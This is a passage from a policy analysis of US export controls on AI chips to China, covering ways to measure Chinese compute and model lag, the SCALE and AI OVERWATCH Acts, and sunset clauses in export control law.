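Until April 2026, Epoch AI's ownership data counted some of the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The changelog from Epoch AI (2026) records the correction and, two weeks later, the addition of smuggled chips. At Epoch AI's middle estimate, that addition would raise China's share by about three percentage points even if no new chips arrived. If a government review doesn't recalculate earlier years after such a change, readers will mistake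 the change for growth.

A review would also need to compare figures from the same period. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it rises by more than half in six months, so comparing a Chinese figure from June with an American one from December would exaggerate the gap.

### Training compute

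A model's training compute is the number of operations used to produce it. An analyst can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed for 60 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". If the chips achieved only 20%, the total would be half as large, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which rate they had achieved.

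Most figures come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records would help because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they do not cover a developer's own data centre. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

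The Institute for Progress's estimate of a 16-fold American advantage is for available computing capacity, not the compute developers used for particular models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up estimates for individual models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database. These figures cover only the models in the database, so a Chinese company could lower China's measured share by disclosing less.

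Distillation also distorts this measure, because a developer's total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model it copied. Low training compute could therefore mean that a developer was short of chips, had efficient methods or had copied a rival's model.

A review could also count the leading Chinese models trained on Chinese chips. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) credits Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, with several breakthroughs in such training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. A reviewer should ask whether developers used Chinese chips for all the work, including early experiments and failed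 runs, or only part of it.

### Lag in months and the price of running models

A reviewer can measure the lag between American and Chinese models by giving them the same tests. If a Chinese model released in August gets a score that an American model first reached in January, it is seven months behind. Estimates for 2026 range from two months, based on DeepSeek's own results, to eight months, based on CAISI's tests.

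The choice of tests explains some of this spread. A review should include questions that developers have never seen, as CAISI did. It should also drop any test that most models score close to 100% on, because the measured lag shrinks even if the stronger model has moved far ahead on harder work. Release dates can also mislead, because a company that keeps its best model for internal use looks slower than it is.

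The lag in months can stay constant while the gap in ability grows. If American models improve twice as fast as before, a model that is still seven months behind trails by about twice as much in ability. The review should therefore report the difference in scores as well as the lag.

The price of running a model is usually quoted in dollars per million tokens. List prices are easy to collect but can reflect subsidies, discounts or a company's need for customers. The cost to the developer is more useful, and it depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. The second program cut the hardware cost of each answer by almost 80%.

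Hardware prices are easier to compare. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, and the two chips provide equal memory speed per dollar. Scarcity is also raising Chinese prices. Tom's Hardware reports that demand linked to DeepSeek's V4 model has raised the price of the 950PR by about 20%. A yearly survey of what Chinese developers pay to rent one H100-equivalent for an hour would capture both scarcity and hardware cost if it included black-market and overseas rates.

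### Military and surveillance use

The controls' official purpose includes limiting China's military advantage, but no one publishes regular figures on how the Chinese armed forces or police use AI. The China AI Power Report Act would require a description of how each leading model is used by the military and for surveillance, including surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Agencies could draw on procurement notices, research papers and secret intelligence.

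A count of contracts would be a poor measure because it would change with how much the military disclosed. Compute is also a weak guide, since recognising faces or guiding a drone can require far less of it than training a leading language model. A country could be badly short of chips and still have enough for its army. Reviewers would do better to describe specific military systems, identify the chips in them and explain whether the military could have built those systems with chips that the controls allow.

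### Costs to American companies

Nvidia sold 55% of the cards in China's market in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when it sold no H20s in China.

Nvidia's lost sales in China are larger than its overall loss from the export controls. In the same quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to customers outside China, and its revenue from data centre computing was $33.8 billion, up 50% from a year earlier. When customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can make, it can also use the factory capacity for other models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the United States has ceded a $50 billion market to Huawei. Treating that figure as Nvidia's loss assumes it could have won the whole market, but Beijing requires Chinese companies to seek approval before importing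 its chips.

Chinese suppliers made most of the gains. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the total number sold in China rose by about 5%. Huawei's increase of up to 270,000 offset roughly half of Nvidia's decline. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5% and Baidu's chip unit 4%. IDC did not identify the chips, so it is unclear whether these companies also replaced the lost computing power.

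Revenue growth can exaggerate Chinese chipmakers' gains. Moore Threads' revenue rose by 147% in the first half of 2026, but ChinaTalk estimates that the company had shipped only about 25,000 chips by mid-2025, equivalent to fewer than 4,000 H100s. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and some of the growth will come from higher prices. For each supplier, a review should give the number of chips, their compute and their value.

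### When companies design around a measure

A measure based on a threshold becomes less useful once companies have a reason to stay just below the threshold. Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s, whose slower chip-to-chip links kept them outside the 2022 rule. A review in 2023 that counted only restricted chips would have found that legal sales to China had nearly stopped. A count in H100-equivalents would have included the H800 sales, with each H800 counted as one H100.

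H100-equivalents were a misleading measure of the H20, the chip Nvidia made in response to the 2023 rule, because they gave it little weight even though it was very good at running models. The new data centre threshold could also make recorded totals misleading. If operators each rented slightly less than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, the total would fall while actual use stayed the same.

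Technical progress also makes a measure less accurate, even if nobody tries to evade it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, while memory speed doubles about every 3.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed would grow by a factor of about 4.3 in three years, and memory speed by a factor of about 1.9. A review that used only H100-equivalents would increasingly overstate what new chips can do on tasks limited by memory speed.

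Reviewers can reduce both problems by using other measures alongside the one in the rule. They can also count how many chips fall just below a limit. If sales cluster there, companies are probably designing chips to stay under it, and the chips' other features are worth examining. These checks are especially important for the SCALE Act, which would use an official measurement to help set the limit.

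### A minimum set for yearly use

Six measures would cover most of the claims Congress argues about, but none can show by itself that the controls caused a change.

| Yearly measure | Claim it can support | Needed for a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compute added in China from legal imports, smuggling and domestic production | More or less computing power is reaching China | Totals for arithmetic and memory speed, with corrections to earlier years |
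| Chips that China could make with only Chinese-made memory | China can or cannot replace foreign supplies | Exclusion of stockpiles and smuggled parts |
| Compute that Chinese and American companies can use, with rented chips shown separately | Chinese developers have less compute than American ones | One date for both countries, and each chip assigned only to its user |
| Price of renting one H100-equivalent for an hour | Compute costs Chinese developers more | Overseas and black-market prices |
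| Lag in months on common tests, with the difference in scores | Chinese models are behind American ones | Some unseen tests, and none that most models have mastered |
| Chip sales in China by supplier, in units, compute and dollars | American companies are losing business, and to whom | Sales that American companies made elsewhere instead |

The six measures exclude factory yield and training compute because outsiders cannot check them well enough to compare one year with the next. Intelligence agencies could still report both in a classified annex, along with their descriptions of military use. The first review should calculate all six measures back to 2022 where the data allow. Otherwise Congress would have to wait until the second report to see any change.

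## Export limits tied to an assessment

Two bills would make export decisions depend on assessments that BIS could otherwise publish and then ignore. Under the SCALE Act, a yearly assessment of Chinese chip production would determine the fastest chip that China could buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require officials to assess each proposed sale and certify its effects to Congress before approving it. It would also stop all approvals until the Commerce Department had sent Congress a broader strategy.

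### How the SCALE Act would set a ceiling

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed a rolling threshold in 2025, after the administration allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, he urged the department to permit only chips slightly better than the best that Chinese factories could make at scale. The committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* describes the aim as keeping China dependent on American technology while limiting its AI capabilities. A slightly better American chip would give Alibaba a reason not to buy from Huawei but add little to what Alibaba could already do. Moolenaar also wanted to limit China's total compute to 10% of the American total.

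In April 2026 he introduced a version of the idea in the U.S. Congress as the *SCALE Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) would have 180 days to publish metrics for AI chips, covering at least processing power, the speed of links between chips, and memory. Within 90 days of each update to the metrics, they would report to four congressional committees on Chinese AI hardware. The report would separate Chinese chips from imported ones and include chips that Chinese companies own or can rent abroad.

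Within a year of enactment, and at least yearly after that, the Secretary would use the findings to set a ceiling on chip performance. The ceiling could be at most 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip, and officials would have to refuse a licence for any chip above it, including for remote use. To qualify, a Chinese chip would need to have a Chinese designer, be made in China, and be in sustained production, not just a prototype, at a volume that could meet at least 25% of yearly demand among buyers from the restricted countries. If no chip qualified, officials would have to refuse every application.

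The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that demand is one million chips a year and that a single score captures performance.

| Chinese chip | Performance score | Made per year | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400,000 | 40% |
| B | 140 | 200,000 | 20% |
| C | 200 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

Only Chip A passes the 25% test, so the highest permitted ceiling is 110% of its performance, or 110. An American company could apply to sell a chip that scored 108, but not one that scored 120. If the ceiling were instead 110% above Chip A's performance, it would be 210, higher than even the prototype, Chip C. Chip B would qualify if its production rose from 200,000 to 250,000, and the maximum ceiling would then rise from 110 to 154.

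The export ceiling depends heavily on whether Commerce counts related chips as one item. IDC's market data imply that Chinese customers bought about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026, or roughly 4 million a year, so a chip would need a volume of about 1 million to qualify. None of the three Huawei chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate reaches 1 million alone, but the 950PR and 950DT, which use the same processor, total 1.07 million. If Commerce treated them as one item, the ceiling could be as high as 110% of a TPP of about 8,000, or about 8,800. If it treated them as two, no Chinese chip would qualify and all sales would stop.

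Either way, officials would have to refuse licences for the H200, which has a TPP of nearly 16,000. The Act would end the sales that BIS began allowing in January 2026.

The Secretary would also have to decide what "demand" means. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips in less than six months, far more than Chinese customers bought. If demand included these unmet requests, even the two 950 models together would not meet it.

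The bill also does not explain how to rank chips that differ on several metrics. An American chip such as the H20 could be below the ceiling on arithmetic but above it on memory. The Secretary could require a chip to pass on every metric or combine the metrics into one score, and that choice would determine whether companies could sell chips that are weak at training but very good at running models. The H20 may fall outside the bill's definition of AI hardware, which relies mainly on control list entries with higher processing thresholds, though Commerce could add it by regulation.

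### The limit on China's total compute

The Act also limits total compute. Officials would have to presume denial of any licence that would raise the AI hardware available to China and the other countries of concern above 5% of the amount in use in the United States. An applicant could try to overcome this presumption, but the Act provides no exceptions to the ceiling on individual chips.

Suppose the United States has 10 million units of compute, so that the limit is 500,000, and China has 430,000. A sale of 50,000 units would bring China to 480,000 and avoid the presumption, while a sale of 100,000 would bring China to 530,000 and trigger the presumption. If Chinese factories added 60,000 units before either sale, even the smaller sale would trigger it. The limit would also rise with American capacity, reaching 1 million if the United States doubled its compute to 20 million units.

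China is already far over the limit. Epoch AI's location estimate implies that the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would have put the limit at about 720,000. ChinaTalk's figure for China is 2.8 million, or 19% of the American total, and Chinese-made chips alone come to over 6%. The United States would need about 56 million H100-equivalents for China's 2.8 million to fall within the limit.

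Moolenaar's bill halved the percentage he had proposed in 2025. It applies to licences because US law cannot stop Huawei from making chips for Chinese customers. For now, every licence application for a chip below the performance ceiling would still face a presumption of denial.

Two drafting choices make the result less certain. The total includes hardware "accessible" to Chinese companies through remote access, which might mean only the chips they rent or the much larger number that cloud companies would be willing to rent to them. The presumption also applies only if a licence "would cause" the total to exceed 5%. An exporter could argue that once the total is above 5%, no new sale causes it to exceed the limit. Officials would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the limit's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

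A sale within both limits would still need certifications like those in the January 2026 rule. The cap at half of American shipments would apply to "the same hardware". A chip weak enough to stay under the performance ceiling might have few American buyers, in which case the company could sell little of it to China.

### Where the rules conflict

The Act's statement of policy includes limiting Chinese chip production by "crowding out their domestic markets with United States AI hardware". If American sales succeeded in limiting production, the Act would then block further sales. In the invented example, suppose American companies sold enough to reduce output of Chip A from 400,000 to 240,000. No Chinese chip would then meet the 25% test, and officials would have to refuse all licences. Chinese buyers would go back to Chip A, its output would recover, and the next assessment could allow American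 sales again.

American companies and their customers would find it hard to plan around such a cycle. A Chinese buyer who might lose access to Nvidia's chips every other year would have good reason to keep buying from Huawei. The 5% limit and the cap based on American sales would probably prevent the problem, but only by stopping American companies from selling enough to crowd anyone out, which would also make the policy fail.

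Another provision bars the Secretary from lowering the ceiling from one assessment period to the next, unless the Secretary states in writing that a reduction is necessary to address "a specific and identified national security threat". This appears to conflict with the duty to refuse all licences when no Chinese chip qualifies, because a total refusal is in effect a ceiling of zero. The two rules are consistent if a total refusal suspends the ceiling rather than lowering it, which is probably the better reading. If a total refusal counted as lowering the ceiling, the duty to refuse could apply only before the Secretary had set a first ceiling or where the Secretary had identified such a threat.

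A smaller fall in Chinese output creates a conflict that is harder to resolve. Suppose Chip B qualifies in the second year and the Secretary raises the ceiling to 154. In the third year, production problems reduce output of Chip B to 220,000, so only Chip A qualifies. The 110% rule now requires a ceiling of 110 or less, while the rule against reductions requires at least 154. The Secretary could resolve the conflict by identifying a threat, but calling a Chinese production failure a threat would be odd.

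The assessment could block sales but would never require the government to allow them. The bill says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to "decontrol or reduce export control thresholds based on assessment findings" or to approve a licence. Reducing a threshold normally brings more chips under control, but next to "decontrol" it presumably means relaxing the limits. The 110% figure is also only a maximum. A Secretary could set the first ceiling at 60% of the best Chinese chip's performance and leave it there while Chinese chips improved.

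The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents the bill as a predictable system that lets American companies compete where it is safe. Companies could mainly predict what they would not be allowed to sell. If China mass-produced a chip as good as the H200, the usual foreign-availability argument would be that refusing to sell the H200 achieved little. The Act would let the Secretary raise the ceiling in response but would not require it.

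### Incentives to distort the assessment

Tying a legal limit to a number gives people who want a different limit a reason to change the number. If Beijing wanted better American chips, it could concentrate production on its fastest model. In the example, raising output of Chip B by 50,000 would allow the United States to raise the ceiling by 40%. State-owned data centres could place the extra orders even if they did not need the chips. This would be easier than faking the output, because American analysts would find real chips in use.

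If Beijing wanted to protect Huawei, it could hide production or divide it among many models so that none passed the 25% test. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the risk of giving Huawei a protected home market as the strongest argument against strict controls. But Beijing can protect that market without a misleading American assessment. According to Khawam, it told companies not to buy the H20 and reportedly required them to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones.

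The limit on total compute would make it harder for Beijing to deceive American analysts. Beijing would want them to overestimate production of its best chip, because a higher estimate could raise the ceiling, but to underestimate the country's total stock, because a high total could trigger a presumption of denial. Analysts could look for a mismatch between the two, such as a chip with very high reported output but few known installations.

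American companies would also gain from particular findings. Nvidia would benefit from a high estimate of Huawei's output and a low estimate of Chinese demand. It might have reason to hold back sales so that Huawei stayed above the 25% threshold. AI developers that compete with Chinese ones would benefit from the opposite findings.

The most important pressure on the demand estimate might come from inside the US government. Suppose Chip A's output had fallen to 280,000. With demand at 1 million, it would supply 28% and qualify. With demand at 1.2 million, it would supply only 23%, and officials would have to refuse every licence. That 20% difference in estimated demand would decide the outcome, and published estimates of the Chinese market differ by more. The DNI would help write the assessment, but the Secretary, whose department also issues the licences, would apply the 25% test.

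A president who wanted to open sales, as Trump did with the H200, could therefore press the Secretary for an estimate that supports doing so. Publishing the metrics would make this harder, but the Secretary could put supporting figures in a classified annex. Congress could reduce the risk by having the DNI make the demand estimate alone, or by averaging three years of figures so that a small error in one year would not open or close the market.

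### Certifying each sale under the AI OVERWATCH Act

House Foreign Affairs chair Brian Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* in December 2025, days after Trump agreed to H200 sales. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced their own *AI OVERWATCH Act* in April 2026. The bill takes its 30-day notice from arms sales law and makes approval depend on officials' judgment of each transaction. It has no formula that raises the limits as Chinese chips improve.

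The version that Mast's committee approved in January and the Senate bill both divide chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse licences for "restricted" chips, which include those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell models. Chips first sold after 1 January 2026 could be restricted at a TPP of 4,800 or less, so Nvidia could not design another model with a TPP just under 21,000 to avoid the restriction. The H200 would be a "covered" chip, which BIS could license after notifying Congress. The Senate bill would end existing licences for covered chips on enactment, including the approvals for nearly 880,000 chips that Mast disclosed in November.

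At least 30 days before approving a sale, the head of BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and proposed licence, including the buyer, quantity and conditions. For notices that arrive between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away, the period would be 60 days.

Thirty days may be too short to study a complex sale. Khawam notes that congressional staff reviewing arms sales usually get another 20 to 40 days of informal notice, during which they can request briefings and object in private. The AI OVERWATCH Act does not provide for this, and an administration that opposed the Act would have little reason to offer it.

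The Senate bill would require BIS to make four certifications with each notice, and to supply the analysis behind them.

BIS would have to certify that it had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer had not supported, and would not support, the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. It would also have to certify that the US government had no information to the contrary. BIS would struggle to certify this about Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The certification covers indirect support, so it could also exclude any large Chinese cloud company with police or military customers.

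The "no information" test would discourage officials from investigating buyers, because an agency could more easily certify a buyer it knew nothing about. The bill partly guards against this by covering information held anywhere in the US government, including intelligence reports. It could not stop chips from reaching a buyer without a licence. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Reuters found that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s in October despite being on an export blacklist.

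BIS would have to certify that a sale would not harm the defence industrial base, including American customers' access to chips and major parts such as high-bandwidth memory. The original House bill went further, requiring enough parts to meet "the entirety of the demand" of American customers, which no official could honestly certify during a shortage.

The certification on relative computing power might be the hardest to make. BIS would have to state that a sale would not harm the American advantage over China in the total computing capacity installed in each country. Suppose the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Selling China another 100,000 would reduce the ratio to 6.9 to 1. On a strict reading, BIS could not certify any sale that added to China's capacity.

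The bill does not specify a baseline, so the same sale could pass or fail depending on what BIS compares it with. BIS could argue that the buyer would otherwise have installed Chinese chips of equal power, so the sale changed nothing. Or it could compare the ratio after the sale with last year's, in which case growth in American data centres might hide the sale's effect.

The remaining certification, that approval would not harm national security, leaves most of the judgment to BIS. The notice would also include a technical assessment of the sale's effect on American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips, and any alternative assessment by the DNI. A dissent from the DNI could be more useful to Congress than the certifications, because BIS would write those to support a decision it wanted to make.

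### A strategy that unlocks sales

The Senate bill would require BIS to refuse all licences for covered chips until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so a Secretary who opposed sales could keep the ban in place by never finishing it. A Secretary who wanted to sell chips would have reason to finish quickly, even if the analysis suffered.

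The strategy's conclusions would have no direct legal effect. Even if Commerce found that H200 sales greatly helped the Chinese military, the freeze would end two weeks later. Under the SCALE Act, by contrast, a finding that no Chinese chip met the 25% test would itself stop sales. However, a damaging finding in the strategy would make later certifications harder to defend, because members of Congress could compare the two documents.

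Commerce would have to determine in its assessment whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. This would directly test David Sacks's argument for selling to China. The available evidence suggests that China would not stop. Khawam quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who told state media in January that buying Nvidia chips would leave China's determination "unwavering" and that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". But "reduce" is much easier to satisfy than "cease". A slight drop in Huawei's orders might be enough, so Commerce would need to report the size of any reduction.

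The strategy must also analyse, with figures where feasible, what AI capabilities China and the other countries of concern would have if they relied only on chips made with their own equipment and parts. Few of Huawei's 2026 chips could meet this strict condition, because few use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Even those would not meet it if SMIC made their processors on Dutch lithography machines, so the analysis would have to exclude them or estimate what SMIC could produce with Chinese machines instead.

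Such an analysis would estimate how much the United States and its allies could achieve by cutting off chips, machines and parts together. It would not measure the effect of existing controls, which leave many of these supplies available. The result would depend on whether China is assumed to keep using the foreign chips and machines it already has. If China could keep using them, the loss would appear gradually as equipment wore out and models needed more compute. The bill does not specify which assumption to use, so Commerce should publish results for both.

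### How the versions differ

Mast offered another version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June, but the House passed its bill without comparable chip provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The Senate's defence bill became the main route for such provisions. The last column of the table follows the summary in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

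| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 | Senate defence bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution to block a sale | Yes, with faster procedures | No | Yes, without faster procedures | Not mentioned |
| Military use | Safeguards against any support | Same, and no contrary US information | Same as April | No breach of existing end-use or end-user controls |
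| US supply | Enough to meet all American demand | No harm to availability | Same as April | No harm to supply or diversion of factory capacity |
| Relative computing power | Certification | Certification | Certification | Not mentioned |
| Who assesses Chinese chip output | DNI | Commerce, coordinating with the DNI | Same as April | Not mentioned |

The clearest difference between the texts is the joint resolution, which the president could veto. The Business Times describes the Act as letting Congress block licences, which fits both House texts. The Senate bill of April provides only for notice and a 30-day wait. Congress could still pass an ordinary law during that time, but it would have no special procedure. The June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives kept the resolution, but the only licensing details the resolution could reveal were the buyer, the quantity and the chip's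 technical features. The amendment also added a yearly Pentagon report on the Chinese military's use of AI.

The change in who assesses Chinese output also matters. The original House bill would have had the DNI, who does not issue licences, write that part of the strategy. The April and June texts give the job to Commerce.

The July version appears to be considerably weaker on individual sales. Certifying that a sale breaks no existing end-use rule is much easier than certifying that the buyer will never indirectly support the Chinese military. Banks's office describes the Act as writing the January 2026 H200 rule into law, and the certifications in its summary closely match conditions exporters already have to meet. The main change would be that Commerce would have to certify to Congress that those conditions were met. The minimum 18-month ban on the most advanced chips would then be the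 Act's strongest provision.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that negotiators have since added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres, which the White House supplied although it had not endorsed the bill. Eastland reports that the three chip bills went through the final negotiations with minimal changes. If the final text follows the July version, Congress will get a strategy and a statement about each sale, but perhaps not the certification on relative computing power. If the certification is left out, BIS could approve a sale without estimating how much that sale would narrow the American lead in compute.

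## Sunset clauses in export control law

Reports on the AI OVERWATCH Act describe a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but they do not explain what would happen afterwards. Depending on what expires, Nvidia might be free to ship the chips or might still need a licence that BIS could refuse. A sunset clause can end any of four things.

| What ends | Result if nobody renews it | Example |
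|---|---|---|
| An export control | Companies can export without a licence | Foreign policy controls under the Export Administration Act of 1979 |
| A statutory ban on granting licences | The executive can again grant or refuse them | The RESTRICT Act, after five years |
| An agency's power to control exports | The controls need another legal basis | The 1979 Act as a whole |
| A duty to report | Congress stops receiving the information | The China AI Power Report Act |

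When a licence requirement expires, exports loosen at once, but when a ban on granting licences expires, the decision only returns to the executive. If BIS's licence requirement for AI chips expired, Nvidia could ship those chips to Alibaba without a licence. If Congress had forbidden BIS to license the chips and that ban expired, the licence requirement would still apply, and BIS could go on refusing every application. A senator who wants to keep chips out of China would therefore oppose a sunset on the licence requirement, but might accept one on the ban to win the votes to pass it.

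Who can renew an expiring control also matters. Under the 1979 Act, the president could extend a foreign policy control by writing to Congress, but extending a statutory ban takes a new law.

### Time limits in the current bills

Press reports and sponsors' summaries give each of the main chip bans a fixed period. The texts are less uniform.

| Bill | When the ban ends | When officials may change which chips it covers |
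|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT Act | Five years after enactment | After 24 months |
| SAFE Chips Act | No end date | After 30 months |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 text | No end date | 24 months after Commerce delivers its AI strategy |

Only Gregory Meeks's *RESTRICT Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, has a true sunset. Its whole section on advanced chips, including the requirement to refuse licences for China, would expire five years after enactment. But after the first two years, BIS could redefine which chips the ban covers, provided that the change did not harm national security and that BIS consulted two committees 30 days beforehand.

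Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) describes the SAFE Chips Act as halting licences for at least 30 months. Senator Ricketts's office (2025) gives the same period and adds that the executive could then update the technical limits "as it sees fit". The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) is stricter, requiring a majority of the End-User Review Committee, the officials from several departments who manage the Entity List, to approve any change. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to brief Congress 30 days before publishing a change and assess how the resulting sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies, China's military capabilities and the American advantage in computing.

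The committee's members all work for the president, so the vote may not be much of an obstacle. The more important difference from a sunset is that the SAFE Chips Act's ban would continue if nobody acted, while the RESTRICT Act's ban would end.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is harder to classify. According to a news report reprinted in *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, negotiators shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. Yet neither Banks's April bill in the U.S. Congress nor Mast's June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives contains a two-year ban. Both order BIS to refuse licences for these chips indefinitely, but let it change the definition of a restricted chip starting 24 months after the strategy arrives. The "two years" probably refers to that waiting period.

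If so, the 18 months may be a shorter waiting period rather than an expiry date, which would explain why Eastland writes "at least" 18 months. But the Office of Senator Jim Banks says the Act extends the president's policy "for 18 months", which sounds more like an expiry date. The final text is needed to tell which reading is correct.

The six-month difference between 18 months and two years could matter a good deal. If Trump signs the bill in late December 2026 and the period starts that day, an 18-month period would end in June 2028, with about seven months left in his term, while a two-year period would end with less than a month left. If the period starts when the strategy is delivered, as in the April text, every month Commerce takes to write the strategy adds a month to the ban.

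A carelessly drafted sunset clause could also tighten some rules. The April text exempts trusted American companies from certain BIS licence requirements when they send chips to their own data centres in countries not on the arms embargo list. If the 18-month limit applied to the whole section, this exemption would expire along with the ban on China.

Time limits on reports have attracted less attention. The China AI Power Report Act, both in the U.S. Congress version and in its Senate text, would end the reporting duty three years after the first report. If either version became law this December, the reports would run from June 2027 to June 2030. The yearly Pentagon report in Mast's amendment has no end date. A bill on chipmaking equipment in the U.S. Congress would require agencies to identify critical machines every year indefinitely, but a similar June amendment in the U.S. House (2026)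 would end that duty after five years. Restrictions based on the list could then remain in force while the list went out of date.

It is reasonable to end reports that nobody reads, since they take staff away from other work, but Congress can lose useful reports the same way. A 1995 law ended a long list of recurring reporting duties, including the Federal Reserve's duty to report on monetary policy twice a year. That duty lapsed in 2000, and Congress restored it later that year. Reports on Chinese chip production become more useful with each edition because readers can compare them across years, so a requirement limited to four reports would end just as they became most informative.

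### Yearly renewal under the 1979 Act

Congress has put sunsets on export controls before. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* (U.S. Congress, 1979) opens with the finding that Americans' ability to engage in international commerce is "a fundamental concern" of US policy. Many members thought that presidents restricted trade too readily to make a diplomatic point, at the expense of American exporters. An expiry date addressed that concern because exports would become freer if the president did nothing. Today's sponsors mostly worry instead that a president will allow too many exports.

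According to the text on Justia, controls "maintained for foreign policy purposes" expired at the end of 1979 or a year after the president imposed them, whichever was later. The president could extend them for up to a year at a time. To extend a control, he had to consider how likely it was to achieve its purpose given what other countries could supply, how other governments would react, what the control would cost American exporters, and whether officials could enforce it. He then had to report his conclusions to Congress.

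According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Export Administration Act (S.737 - H.R.4034)*, the House bill included a phrase under which controls would lapse "unless their efficacy is annually established" in reports open to Congress and the public. This would have required officials to show evidence that a control works, a stricter standard than a duty to give conclusions about it, which they could meet with only an opinion.

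The yearly deadline did not apply to controls based on national security. It would probably still have applied to the AI chip limits, because BIS's regulations list them as "regional stability" controls, which the Commerce Department treated as foreign policy controls under the Act. The President would then have had to extend the October 2022 rule every year and give reasons for doing so.

Jimmy Carter made the first extension on 29 December 1979, two days before the deadline and three months after he signed the Act. In *Export Controls for Foreign Policy Purposes*, Carter (1979) sent Congress a list of the controls he was extending, his conclusions on the statutory criteria, and the alternatives he had tried or his reasons for extending a control without trying any. This was more than BIS now provides in its annual report, but Carter was assessing his own policy, and a weak assessment did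 not prevent the extension.

In later decades the Commerce Department produced these reports every January. In them it assessed each group of controls, such as those on police equipment or on exports to countries that supported terrorism, against the criteria under fixed headings. Typically, the Secretary determined that the controls were likely to achieve their purpose, even where foreign companies sold the same goods. The department invited public comments beforehand and recorded industry's objections in the reports, but the conclusion seldom changed from year to year.

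Presidents did drop foreign policy controls in this period, though usually for reasons that had little to do with the yearly renewal deadline. Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan. The embargo lasted past its first anniversary, and Ronald Reagan lifted it in April 1981 because he had promised farmers he would. Yearly renewal therefore seems to have produced regular written justifications but only occasional reconsideration. The justifications had some value because exporters could read and dispute the government's case for each control. No equivalent exists for the chip limits.

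### How the Act lapsed and the controls survived

The 1979 Act was also due to expire, in 1983. Without it, BIS's predecessor would have had no authority to require any licences. In theory this gave Congress great leverage, because a president who wanted any export controls had to accept whatever terms Congress attached to the renewal.

Presidents could keep export controls in force after the statute expired by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. When the 1979 Act lapsed on 14 October 1983, Reagan (1983) informed Congress in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the Continuation of Export Control Regulations* that he had used IEEPA that same day to keep the whole system in effect, so exporters followed the same regulations as before.

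Congress revived the Act that December, and the pattern repeated itself four times.

| Period when the Act had lapsed | Length |
|---|---|
| October to December 1983 | 2 months |
| March 1984 to July 1985 | 15 months |
| September 1990 to March 1993 | 2½ years |
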